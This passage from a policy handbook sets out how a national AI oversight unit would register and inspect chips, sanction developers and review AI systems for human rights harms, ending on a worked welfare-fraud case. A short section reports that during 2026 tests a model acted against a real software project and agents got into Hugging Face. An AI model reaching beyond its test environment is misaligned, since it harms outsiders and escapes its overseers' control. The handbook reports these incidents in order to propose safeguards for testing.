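| International liaison | 5 | Declarations to the global body and arrangements for its inspectors | Director, with a right of direct contact with the global body |

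A five-member commission heads the unit. Parliament appoints its members by a two-thirds majority for single six-year terms that end in different years, so that no government can replace them all at once. Only a court can remove a member, and only for serious misconduct or incapacity. The commission hires the director, approves the annual report and answers questions from a parliamentary committee. A minister may propose the unit's total budget and publish general policy guidance, but may not give instructions on a case.

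Suppose inspectors find 2,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse. They write a report, which the director can comment on but not alter. Technical evaluation staff estimate how much training the chips could have done, and the legal division drafts a pause order for the director to sign and a judge to review. Two members of the commission who took no part in the investigation then decide the fine, so that the people who built the case do not also judge it. International liaison staff inform the global body and send the foreign ministry a copy. The ministry can add comments but cannot hold the message back.

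## Registering, inspecting and sanctioning AI developers

In the sample case, inspectors find 2,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse. They can tell the chips are undeclared only if the unit already knows which chips the country's companies own and where they keep them. Most of the unit's casework builds this knowledge through registration, comparison with other records, site visits and tests of models.

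No country yet registers, inspects or sanctions AI developers under an AI treaty. The procedure below draws on nuclear safeguards, US export controls and draft AI treaties. It assumes limits like those in the coalition draft, which requires approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and bans those above 10^24.

### Building the register

The register covers chips, data centres and developers. Each chip's entry gives its serial number, model, owner and location, so an official can trace a developer to its data centres and the chips in them.

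The unit starts by registering the chips that already exist. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a census based on chip makers' records and any existing government registries. It recommends a low threshold for registration, because registering is a small burden and makes it much easier to supervise small clusters later if they turn out to be dangerous.

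Sales records can identify the owners of most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. The buildings that house the chips are harder to find. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, identified facilities that hold 15% of the chips. A national unit should find more, since it can legally require owners to give an address.

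It makes sense to start with the largest sites, because most chips are in a few large facilities. Scher and colleagues would have authorities monitor clusters with the computing capacity of more than 10,000 H100 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years to find the rest. The unit would therefore cover most chips within days, before it had reached most clusters. However, the delay would also give owners of small clusters more time to hide them.

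After the census, declarations keep the register up to date. The coalition draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, even within one country. It also treats broken and surplus chips as working until officials certify their destruction, so that an owner can't write off a chip and keep using it. Before a training run that needs approval, inspectors receive the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute.

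Cloud companies would declare what their customers use. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose reports twice a year, based on this formula:

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. A cloud company that can't measure utilisation can estimate it from power use or assume a standard value. A customer could stay below a reporting threshold by renting from several companies, so the unit has to add up the reports for each customer.

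The companies report all of these figures themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United Kingdom and the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, all relied on self-reported compute and had no independent technical way to verify it.

### Comparing declarations with other records

Checking customs and sales records is the cheapest method of inspection. An official picks a random sample of chips and traces each one from manufacturer to data centre by comparing the invoice, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse log. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low, because a moderately skilled smuggler can forge documents or hide behind shell companies. It still catches careless mistakes and crude fraud.

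Regulators often lose track of chips when they are resold. A few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Under US export rules, a chip maker is generally not responsible for what a reseller does unless it knew of a planned diversion, though it is not allowed to deliberately avoid finding out. An implementing law could solve much of this problem domestically by requiring every reseller to report each sale to the register.

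Power records and satellite images can reveal sites that nobody declared, but only fairly large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
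| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one test, software for detecting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed every site below that size. This was a single study with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners were not trying to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out.

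A steady 10 MW load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. Ansari adds that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. The unit should therefore use power data to decide where to send inspectors, and should not fine anyone based on that data alone.

### Counting chips like nuclear material

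Nuclear safeguards offer a way to find missing chips without knowing where they went. The operator compares its books with a physical inventory of each measured area, known as a material balance area. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the amount that should be there according to the records. MUF, or material unaccounted for, is the difference between that amount and PE.

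For chips, each data centre or warehouse can be a balance area, and the unit can add them up into a national balance. In an invented example, a country has 50,000 H100-equivalents at the start of the year. Over the year it imports 12,000, exports 2,000 and scraps 1,000:

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 50,000 |
| Imports | +12,000 |
| Exports | −2,000 |
| Scrapped | −1,000 |
| Expected | 59,000 |
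| Counted | 58,400 |
| Missing | 600 |

The gap is about 1% of the expected stock. In a plant that processes uranium as a powder or liquid, some gap is normal because measurements are imprecise and material sticks to the equipment, so inspectors check whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. When inspectors can count items one by one, the gap should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Chips are countable and have serial numbers, so the unit should apply this stricter rule to them.

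There may be an innocent explanation. The 600 chips may have been on a lorry or at a repair shop on the day of the count, or a clerk may have entered a delivery twice. Someone may also have used the wrong rate to convert newer chips into H100-equivalents. To avoid conversion errors, the unit should keep its accounts by serial number and convert only the totals.

The other lines also need checking. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year because of faults. At that rate, a stock of 50,000 would lose about 225 chips a year, not 1,000. The owners may have retired an old model, but inspectors should ask for the destruction certificates. If 500 of the certificates were false, the real gap would be 1,100.

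The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists ways to conceal a diversion of nuclear material, and most would also work with chips. An owner could overstate what it scrapped, understate what it received, put dummy items in the racks, or borrow chips from another site for the day of the inspection. Inspectors can detect borrowing by counting chips at several sites on the same day, and they can detect dummies by switching on the equipment.

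### Inspection intervals and counting errors

Suppose each chip performs 10^15 operations per second at best and achieves 40% of that. The 600 missing chips then perform 2.4 × 10^17 operations per second. The table compares them with 16 chips, the largest cluster that the coalition draft leaves unmonitored:

| Chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | About 12 hours | About 48 days |
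| 16 | About 18 days | About 5 years |

Scher and colleagues calculated shorter times than these for 16 chips because they assumed a faster number format and 50% utilisation. On their assumptions, the 600 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 19 days, and a cautious unit would plan for that shorter time.

No realistic schedule of counts can stop 600 hidden chips from passing the lower threshold, since they need only half a day. Counts can help to protect the upper one. If chips disappear just after a count, the unit won't notice until the next one, and the number that could finish a banned run in the meantime depends on the interval:

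| Time between counts | Chips that could reach 10^24 FLOP in that time | Share of 59,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | About 4,100 | 7% |
| 1 month | About 960 | 1.6% |
| 3 months | About 320 | 0.5% |
| 1 year | About 80 | 0.1% |

The draft's 90-day update of the register would therefore be too slow to catch the 600 chips. With a monthly count, the unit would notice the gap and have at least 18 days to find the chips before they reached 10^24 FLOP. On the faster assumptions, the run could finish before the monthly count, but weekly counts would leave about 12 days to search. Nobody could count 59,000 chips by hand every week, but servers can report their own serial numbers automatically, and inspectors can check a sample in person.

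The table also shows how much counting error the unit can accept. A tolerance of 1% would let 590 chips go missing. An owner could also remove 50 chips a month, staying within the tolerance each time, and all 600 would be gone by the end of the year. The IAEA would call this protracted diversion. The unit should therefore carry every unexplained serial number forward, however small the monthly gap.

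Checking a random sample of chips will usually reveal a large shortfall but can easily miss a small one. Suppose the owners claim that all 59,000 chips are present when 600 are missing. If inspectors look for 300 serial numbers chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 16 are missing, the chance falls to 8%, and inspectors would have to check about 10,000 chips to get back to 95%.

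### Where chip accounting fails

A perfect balance shows that the chips are in the right place, but not how they are being used. The 58,400 chips that inspectors counted could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 hours. The unit therefore also needs to compare the total time that chips were active with the time that declared uses explain, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls compute accounting.

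This comparison has to be very precise. Over 30 days, 58,400 chips provide about 42 million chip-hours. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 1.7% of the total. If the declared uses leave 2% of the chip-hours unexplained, that 2% could include a banned run.

Distributed training makes the size limits harder to enforce. A developer could split the 600 chips among 38 buildings, with no more than 16 in each, and link them over the internet. The coalition draft forbids this, because chips that work together count as one cluster, but no single building would stand out. Slow connections make such training less efficient, although methods are improving. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres, and consider tracking chips more reliable than searching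 for buildings.

Better algorithms shorten all the times in the tables. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, the 600 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10^24 FLOP model in 16 days a year from now, and in about five days after two years. The unit would have to count more often to give the same protection.

The balance doesn't include chips abroad. A developer can rent these from a foreign cloud company and train a model without moving any hardware. The unit can require developers to declare such rentals, but it needs the other country's unit to check the declarations. It also needs that unit to confirm that the 2,000 exported chips arrived.

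*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that even thorough checks on monitored chips cannot rule out the use of forbidden methods in small secret data centres. The checks do keep those methods off the largest clusters, where they would matter most.

### Choosing and inspecting sites

The sample organisation has 25 inspectors. If they work in pairs and spend two weeks on each case, including preparation and the report, they can make about 250 visits a year. They should choose most sites by risk, using signs such as a gap in the chip balance, power use that doesn't match the declaration or a change of owner. They should choose the rest at random, so that no owner can rule out a visit.

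Avellar and Grunewald describe an inspection in four steps. The company sends its inventory, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. At the site, inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register. They take photographs with the time and location attached, then write a report on any discrepancies.

A US case shows how inspectors can be deceived. In 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, to replace equipment that had already left for China. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore check people's identities against the list they received, look for signs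 of tampering on labels and make sure that the servers run. Advanced AI chips also contain a secret cryptographic key, so a chip can prove its identity when switched on in a way that a sticker can't fake.

Other methods save travel, and the unit can combine them:

| Method | What it can show | How it can fail | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Chips are present and working | Replicas, or chips borrowed for the day | High |
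| Live video tour | Staff can show any rack the inspector asks for | AI-generated video or a staged room | Medium |
| Random return request | The owner can send in a chosen chip within 24 to 48 hours | Altered serial numbers | High |
| Location check by signal delay | A running chip is close to a trusted server | Chips in storage don't respond, and owners can manipulate network routes | High |
| Review of cloud records | How much compute each customer used | False logs, or use spread over several companies | Medium |

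The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgements, not test results. They were also thinking of a US agency checking exports, so some ratings may be too generous for a unit whose own government might help hide chips.

Random return requests look especially useful for a small unit. The owner removes the chip from its server and posts it to the unit's laboratory, which tests it and returns it. Data centres replace faulty chips all the time, so removing a few more causes little disruption. In the invented example, 100 requests would have a 64% chance of including at least one of the 600 missing chips.

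Location checks are also cheap. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing such a system. Scher and colleagues note that owners could refuse to install the software, but an implementing law could make installation a condition of the data centre's licence.

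Inspectors can analyse power use and network traffic to check what the chips are doing. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a developer that disguises its work. Inspectors can also rerun part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust and see whether the results match.

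A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip would be better than either method, but it doesn't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. A treaty that took effect before then would need on-site inspectors.

### Testing models

Tests of a finished model can show whether the developer's account of its training is plausible. Suppose a developer declares a model with 20 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens of training data. Training it would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. If the data centre logged 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the project, half the compute is unexplained and the total exceeds the ban's threshold. The developer may have restarted a failed run or trained a different model.

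The unit also tests what the model can do, such as help someone break into computer networks. Inspectors first have to make sure they have the right model, because a developer could hand over a weaker version and keep the stronger one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected area of the chip, which can confirm that the code and the model's parameters are the same as those in use, without revealing them to the tester. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government, and that the science of testing models is still at an early stage. A good result therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe.

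Few governments have enough specialists for this work, so most units will need outside assessors. Two American developers, Anthropic in October 2026 and OpenAI in November, gave embedded assessors access inside the company, but both kept the right to redact what the assessors publish.

A company may have a sound reason to redact a passage, for example because it would help rivals or attackers, but readers then can't check any conclusion based on that passage. A company could also use its redaction rights to hide an embarrassing result.

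Government inspectors can have a stronger position than assessors a developer admits voluntarily, because the developer can end a voluntary arrangement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, places two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, whether the operator wants them or not.

A national unit can use the same assessors, but the law should give them access in the unit's name, so that a developer cannot withdraw it after an unfavorable report. The unit should receive the full report. The company should be able to request redactions only in the public version, and the unit should decide whether to accept them. Assessors can gather evidence and give opinions, but officials should make the decisions that affect a company's rights.

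Private auditors could also take over some routine chip counts. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US government accredit these auditors, which it does not currently do. The unit should choose the auditors, as it chooses evaluators, and repeat some of the counts itself.

### Keeping official tests safe

A government test can itself cause harm. In July 2026, a model acted against a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The same month, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got into Hugging Face.

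A tester may have good reason to switch off a model's safeguards or connect it to the internet, because a restricted test can miss dangerous abilities. Either choice makes it easier for the model to harm people outside the test.

A unit with legal powers should have at least these rules for its own tests:

- Dangerous tests run on an isolated network with copies of websites and software projects.
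- If a test needs the real internet, a senior official outside the test team approves it in writing and limits which sites the model can reach.
- A person watches the test live and can stop it at once.
- The unit tells anyone affected within a day and pays for any damage.
- Somebody outside the unit investigates serious incidents.

The rules should bind contractors too. A unit that ignored them would find it hard to punish a developer for the same mistake.

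### From a finding to a decision

In the invented example, the unit has to act before it knows why the 600 chips are missing. On the first day, it asks the owners for an explanation, orders them to keep all logs and stops further transfers or scrapping. Within two days, inspectors repeat the count at the sites where it fell short. They trace the missing serial numbers to their last recorded location, which may narrow the search to a few servers. If the chips are standard H100s, they would fill 75 eight-chip servers.

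Together the chips would draw about 0.6 MW, so satellite images are unlikely to help. The inspectors would do better to talk to drivers, electricians and repair companies. If the chips are still missing after a week, the unit can apply for warrants to search the buildings most likely to hold them.

Before it imposes a penalty, the unit should send the company its evidence and allow time for a reply, perhaps 14 days. It can act sooner to stop a possible breach. The coalition draft requires chips to be switched off if inspectors can't establish what they are doing, and inspectors then check that the chips stay off. A shutdown order protects the public during the investigation, and the unit can lift it as soon as the company explains what the chips are doing.

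### The ladder of sanctions

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between enforcement that blocks a breach in advance, such as licensing, and enforcement that follows one, such as fines and the seizure of chips. A unit needs several sanctions of the second kind, because if it could only send a warning letter or shut down a company, it would usually send the letter.

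| Sanction | Suitable case | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Correction notice | Honest mistake with little risk | The company corrects its declaration within 14 days |
| Formal warning | Repeated mistakes or late declarations | The unit counts the chips every month at the company's expense |
| Fine | Negligence, or failure to obey a notice | The company pays a share of its worldwide turnover |
| Pause order | Signs that a training run is exceeding its licence | The run stops and officials secure the latest copy of the model |
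| Loss of licence | Serious or repeated breach | Data centres may no longer rent chips to the developer |
| Seizure and shutdown | Hidden cluster or banned training run | Officials take the chips and all copies of the model |
| Prosecution | Deliberate deception | The people responsible face a criminal court |

The unit can start with any measure in the table. A manager who forges destruction certificates should face prosecution even if the company has never had a warning. A pause order can come at any stage, because it depends on the danger and not on anyone's guilt.

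The EU's AI Act sets higher fines for more serious breaches. Its usual upper limits are 1% of worldwide turnover for giving authorities misleading information, 3% for most other breaches and 7% for prohibited uses of AI. Under a compute treaty, a 1% limit would be too low for a false chip declaration, because giving false information is how a company hides a cluster.

The unit should take care when shutting down a data centre, because other customers may depend on it. If a hospital's systems run there, for example, the unit should cut power only to the suspect racks, provided it can identify them. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, since an operator can cut power to a whole building from one point.

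The sanction for the 600 chips should depend on what happened to them. If they turn up at a repair shop and a form is missing, a correction notice is enough. If thieves took them and the owner reported it the same day, the unit might only require better locks. An owner who hid the theft for two months should pay a large fine, because someone could have used the chips to complete a banned training run in that time. If the owner was secretly using them to train a model, the unit should seize the chips and the model, withdraw the licence and pass the case to prosecutors. Companies that promptly report their own problems should get lower penalties, because otherwise they will have a reason to hide them.

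### Following up

A case should stay open after a company is fined or promises to fix the problem, until inspectors have returned, perhaps after 30 days, and checked that it has done so. If the company trained a banned model, inspectors also need to look for copies outside the data centre.

Each new balance in the accounts starts from the last physical count, so next year's would open with 58,400 chips and omit the missing 600. The unit should keep a separate list of their serial numbers and share it with repair companies, customs officers and the global body. A missing chip may then be identified years later, when it responds to a location check or somebody sends it in for repair.

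## Reviewing AI systems for human rights and ethical effects

Chip accounts help a unit enforce limits on training, but many harmful AI systems need very little compute. A model that flags suspicious benefit claims can run on an office computer, and no chip register would reveal it. To supervise such systems, a national unit has to examine their effects on people. The usual tool is a human rights impact assessment, a structured study of how an AI system may affect people's legal rights and how to prevent or repair the harm.

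### Binding law and wider principles

A human rights review tests an AI system against binding law, such as the European Convention on Human Rights or a national ban on discrimination. An ethical review applies wider principles that courts do not enforce. The best-known set is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text adopted in November 2021 by the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. It covers privacy and fairness, as well as subjects that human rights law only partly covers, such as AI's effects on the environment and culture.

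Suppose a city uses AI to screen welfare claimants for fraud but does not screen the firms that receive its business subsidies. If the model flags disabled claimants more often without good reason, the city is probably breaking discrimination law. Whether the city should screen only poor people this way is an ethical question, and doing so may be lawful even if most residents object.

A unit that may sanction only breaches of law has to keep its legal findings separate from its ethical ones. An order or a fine must name the legal rule that the agency or company broke, while an ethical concern can go into a published recommendation. If the unit fined a company for failing to be "human-centred", it would probably lose on appeal. Describing unlawful discrimination as an ethical concern is also a mistake, because the agency may then think that fixing it is optional.

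According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the Framework Convention is meant to apply existing human rights to AI, not to create new ones. A unit that enforces it will mostly apply law that its country already has. The convention does not turn ethical principles into legal duties. Parliament can do that by passing a statute, and a public buyer can write such a principle into a contract with its supplier.

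### What the Framework Convention requires

Once the convention is in force, Article 16 will require each state to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This work starts before anyone uses a system and continues until its retirement. It must account for the severity and likelihood of harm and, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights are at stake. Organisations must document the results, and testing may include giving independent auditors access.

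The state decides who assesses AI systems. It can sort them into risk classes by law, require the organisations that build and use them to assess each one, or do both. Each state must also judge for itself whether some uses are so incompatible with human rights that they need a moratorium or a ban. The explanatory report recommends regular reviews so that a state can lift a ban it no longer needs.

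Article 14, on remedies, requires states to ensure that organisations document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and that the people affected get enough information to contest a decision. A right to sue would be of little use by itself, because people often don't know that an AI system played a part in a decision about them. Those affected must also be able to complain to an authority. In some countries, a public interest group may complain for them.

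Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards, such as human review before or after the decision, when an AI system significantly affects people's rights. The reviewers need the competence and authority to change the result. People must also be told when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot on a government website.

The words "significantly" in both articles and "substantially informed" in Article 14 limit these duties, and each state decides what they mean. An agency could argue that its model only makes suggestions and that a caseworker makes every decision. The implementing law should rule out this argument by stating that an AI system substantially informs a decision if it selects which people officials investigate.

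### Exclusions and private companies

A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a public agency or a company carries them out. Those activities must still comply with other human rights treaties. Matters of national defence fall outside the convention. The convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-use systems to the extent that they serve purposes other than national security. For example, a state would not have to apply the convention if its intelligence service used face recognition to follow a foreign spy, but it would if the police used the same software to find shoplifters.

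The agency that runs the system will usually be the first to claim the exclusion, and it has an interest in claiming it too broadly. A unit should at least be able to ask a judge with a security clearance to check the claim.

The convention exempts research and development as long as nobody has made the system available for use and the testing could not interfere with human rights. Testing a fraud model on real claimants would therefore be covered, but testing it on old, anonymous records probably would not. The EU's AI Act separately exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development, in a provision reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

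The convention's principles apply to municipalities, which count as public authorities, and to private suppliers that act for them, such as a company that runs a municipality's welfare model. A state may replace those principles with other measures, including administrative or voluntary ones, only for other private actors, such as a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications.

The three declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database would give national units different responsibilities. Norway's choice would let its unit judge a bank by the same principles it applies to a ministry, while Ukraine's does not settle its unit's role. Ukraine also excluded its Russian-occupied territory until it regains full control there.

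The EU's declaration covers AI systems that private actors sell, supply or use in the Union, but not exports. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position by digital and human rights groups, points out that European companies may develop systems that the AI Act bans in the EU and sell them abroad.

States can amend their declarations at any time. The convention's drafters expected states that chose other measures to develop their approach as they regulate the private sector further, so a unit's remit may grow without a new treaty.

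### HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method

The convention requires assessments but does not prescribe a method. The Council of Europe offers one called HUDERIA, which covers effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its governing committee approved the general method in February 2025 and a first set of detailed resources a year later. *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (Council of Europe, 2026) presents both as voluntary guidance that states and companies may use in whole or in part. The team responsible for an AI system normally carries out the assessment, and a national unit could then check it.

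**Context-based risk analysis.** The team describes the system's purpose, its data, the people it may affect and how much control humans keep. It looks for risk factors in three places: the field in which the system will work, its design and the way staff will use it. The team then lists the rights at stake and rates each possible harm on four variables:

- scale, or how serious the harm is
- scope, or how many people it affects and for how long
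- reversibility, or how far they can get back to their earlier situation
- probability

The first three make up the severity of the harm. The review can stop here for a system with little or no likely impact, which keeps the work manageable for users such as a small office that wants software to sort its post.

At this stage the team also answers what HUDERIA calls "zero questions" about whether to build or use the system at all. These questions cover whether an existing process would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough, whether the organisation can afford to manage the risks, and how somebody might misuse the system.

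**Stakeholder engagement.** The team identifies the people who have the most at risk or the least influence over the system. It considers how its members' backgrounds may limit what they notice, then sets objectives for the consultation, chooses a method and carries it out. For example, a team of well-paid programmers may not realise that a benefit claimant shares a phone and will miss a message that requires a reply within 24 hours. The team may skip this step, which is a weakness because the people with the most to lose are often the hardest to reach.

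**Risk and impact assessment.** For systems with significant risks, the team works out how each harm it has listed could happen and rates the four variables again in more detail. It looks separately at vulnerable groups and at combined effects with other systems. HUDERIA gives the example of people on low incomes, who may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits.

HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining the ratings. It suggests considering both grave harm to a few people and milder harm to many. An average score could hide either kind of harm, so a unit should ask to see the separate ratings.

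In the mitigation plan, the team decides what to do about each harm. It should first try to avoid the harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier situation, and finally to compensate them. The plan names who is responsible for each measure and explains how people can get a remedy. The team can also return to the zero questions and drop the system.

The assessment continues after launch because a new data source, a change in the law or a shift in the population can make it out of date.

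As of April 2026, the Council of Europe had not yet written the detailed resources for stakeholder engagement and for dividing up responsibilities. Its existing resources were not minimum standards, so a unit could not punish an agency for ignoring HUDERIA unless national law made all or part of the method compulsory.

### Rights assessments under the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. Banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life or health cover must also complete one.

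| | HUDERIA | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, but not yet applicable |
| Who carries it out | Any public or private organisation | Public bodies and certain private users of high-risk AI |
| Subject | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Fundamental rights of the people affected |
| Should the system exist? | Asked at the start and again later | Not an explicit question |
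| Consultation | A separate step, which the team may skip | No explicit duty in the article |
| Result | Mitigation plan | Assessment, with notice of the results to the market surveillance authority |

An Article 27 assessment describes how the organisation will use the system and how often, which groups it may affect and what harm they face. It also covers human oversight and what happens if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation must notify the authority of the results but does not need its approval.

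The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed both the content of the rules and when they apply. Article 27, like the rest of the high-risk rules, will now apply to uses such as welfare, policing and recruitment from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) says the Act takes full effect in 2028, but a welfare office with an older system could have two more years. EDRi says the exemption gives suppliers a reason to bring systems to market before the deadline.

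EU law already requires a data protection impact assessment for risky uses of personal data. The change in content lets an organisation refer to that assessment, or copy in the relevant part, if it already meets one of Article 27's requirements. The EU's AI Office must provide a template that allows for this.

The regulation also changed Article 77, which gives equality bodies, data protection authorities and similar institutions access to documents about AI systems. These bodies must now request the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the supplier or user if necessary, without undue delay. The authority and these bodies must also help each other. The bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to demand documents directly, but EDRi argues that the change weakens oversight because relying on another authority adds delay, particularly in policing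 and migration.

The risk of delay seems real where the market surveillance authority is understaffed. But the new route could help a small equality body that has no other power to demand documents, since a better-known authority would have to collect them for it. A rights body can also ask for a technical test of a high-risk system if the documents do not show whether someone has broken the law, under a part of Article 77 that the regulation did not change.

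### A welfare-fraud model under review

In a hypothetical case, a national benefits agency uses a model to screen 100,000 claimants, 1% of whom are committing fraud. The model flags 80% of the fraudulent claimants and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

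The agency could truthfully advertise the model as 95% accurate, because it classifies 94,850 people correctly, but 86% of the people it flags are honest. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms, and a model that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate.

The case reaches the national unit when a woman complains that her payments have stopped without explanation. The agency's impact assessment covers data security at length but barely mentions wrongful flags. The sample organisation has 15 people for rights reviews. If they work in pairs and spend six weeks on each case, they can complete about 50 a year, so they have to choose which systems to review. This system deserves a full review because it affects many people who may have no savings to fall back on.

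The unit asks for the model's test results, its list of input variables and the instructions to caseworkers. It also asks for the results of past investigations, the letters to claimants and the contract with the supplier. The contract matters because it may allow the supplier to keep the model secret even from the agency.

The unit should also check how the agency arrived at its 1% fraud rate. If officials investigate only people whom the model flags, they can't tell how much fraud it misses. Suppose the agency investigates 2,000 claimants chosen at random and finds 20 cases of fraud. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%. At a rate of 0.5%, the same model would flag 5,375 people, and 93% of them would be honest.

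#### Who bears the errors

The average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 20% of the claimants were born abroad and fraud is equally common among them and everyone else. The review finds that the model wrongly flags 13% of the honest claimants born abroad but only 3% of the other honest claimants:

| | Honest claimants | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 19,800 | 2,574 | 13% |
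| Born in the country | 79,200 | 2,376 | 3% |
| All | 99,000 | 4,950 | 5% |

Immigrants make up a fifth of the claimants and more than half of those wrongly flagged. The model may have treated gaps in address history as suspicious, and recent immigrants often have such gaps. This could produce the disparity even if the model never used country of birth.

A difference of this size does not prove unlawful discrimination, but the agency now has to justify it by showing that the variable serves a legitimate purpose and that no fairer method would work about as well.

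Testing for differences by ethnicity or disability is harder, because EU law restricts the use of such data. The 2026 regulation lets organisations that use AI process sensitive data to find and correct bias, if no other data would do. They must protect the data, give no other party access to it and delete it afterwards. The agency would therefore probably have to run the test itself while the unit checked its method. EDRi worries that such exceptions will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. The exception still seems worthwhile for a welfare model, because the agency has to measure a bias before it can correct it.

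#### Whether the model is proportionate

Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, and the model is much better than chance, since 5,750 random checks would find only about 58 cases. Whether its 5% error rate is acceptable depends on what happens after someone is flagged. It may be acceptable if a caseworker spends 20 minutes on the file while payments continue, but if the agency stops payments before investigating, 4,950 honest people lose their income.

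The agency could also make the model flag fewer people. Suppose that on a stricter setting it catches 60% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the honest claimants:

| Setting | Fraud caught | Honest people flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 800 | 4,950 | 86% |
| Stricter | 600 | 990 | 62% |

The current setting catches 200 more cases of fraud but also flags 3,960 more honest people, or about 20 for each extra case. That is hard to defend if a flag stops someone's rent money. The unit should also ask whether a yearly reminder to report changes in income would prevent more wrongful payments than the model finds.

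#### Decision and remedy

The unit orders the agency to resume payments immediately and to stop suspending them based on a flag. It also gives the agency 60 days to remove the unjustified difference between groups. If the difference remains after that, the agency must switch off the model. Both orders are based on binding law, namely the ban on discrimination and the claimants' right to a fair procedure. In a non-binding part of its report, the unit recommends that the government check recipients of business subsidies with similar care.

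The agency should write to all 5,750 people, since few will know that they have grounds to complain. Honest claimants get their missing payments with interest. If each of them lost one month's benefit of €1,000, the agency owes €4.95 million before interest. Some will have suffered further losses, such as an eviction, that back payments do not cover. The agency also has to delete the wrongful flags and notify any other office that received them. The 800 fraudulent claimants also have a right to an explanation and an appeal, but they must still repay what they were not entitled to.

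#### The SyRI judgment

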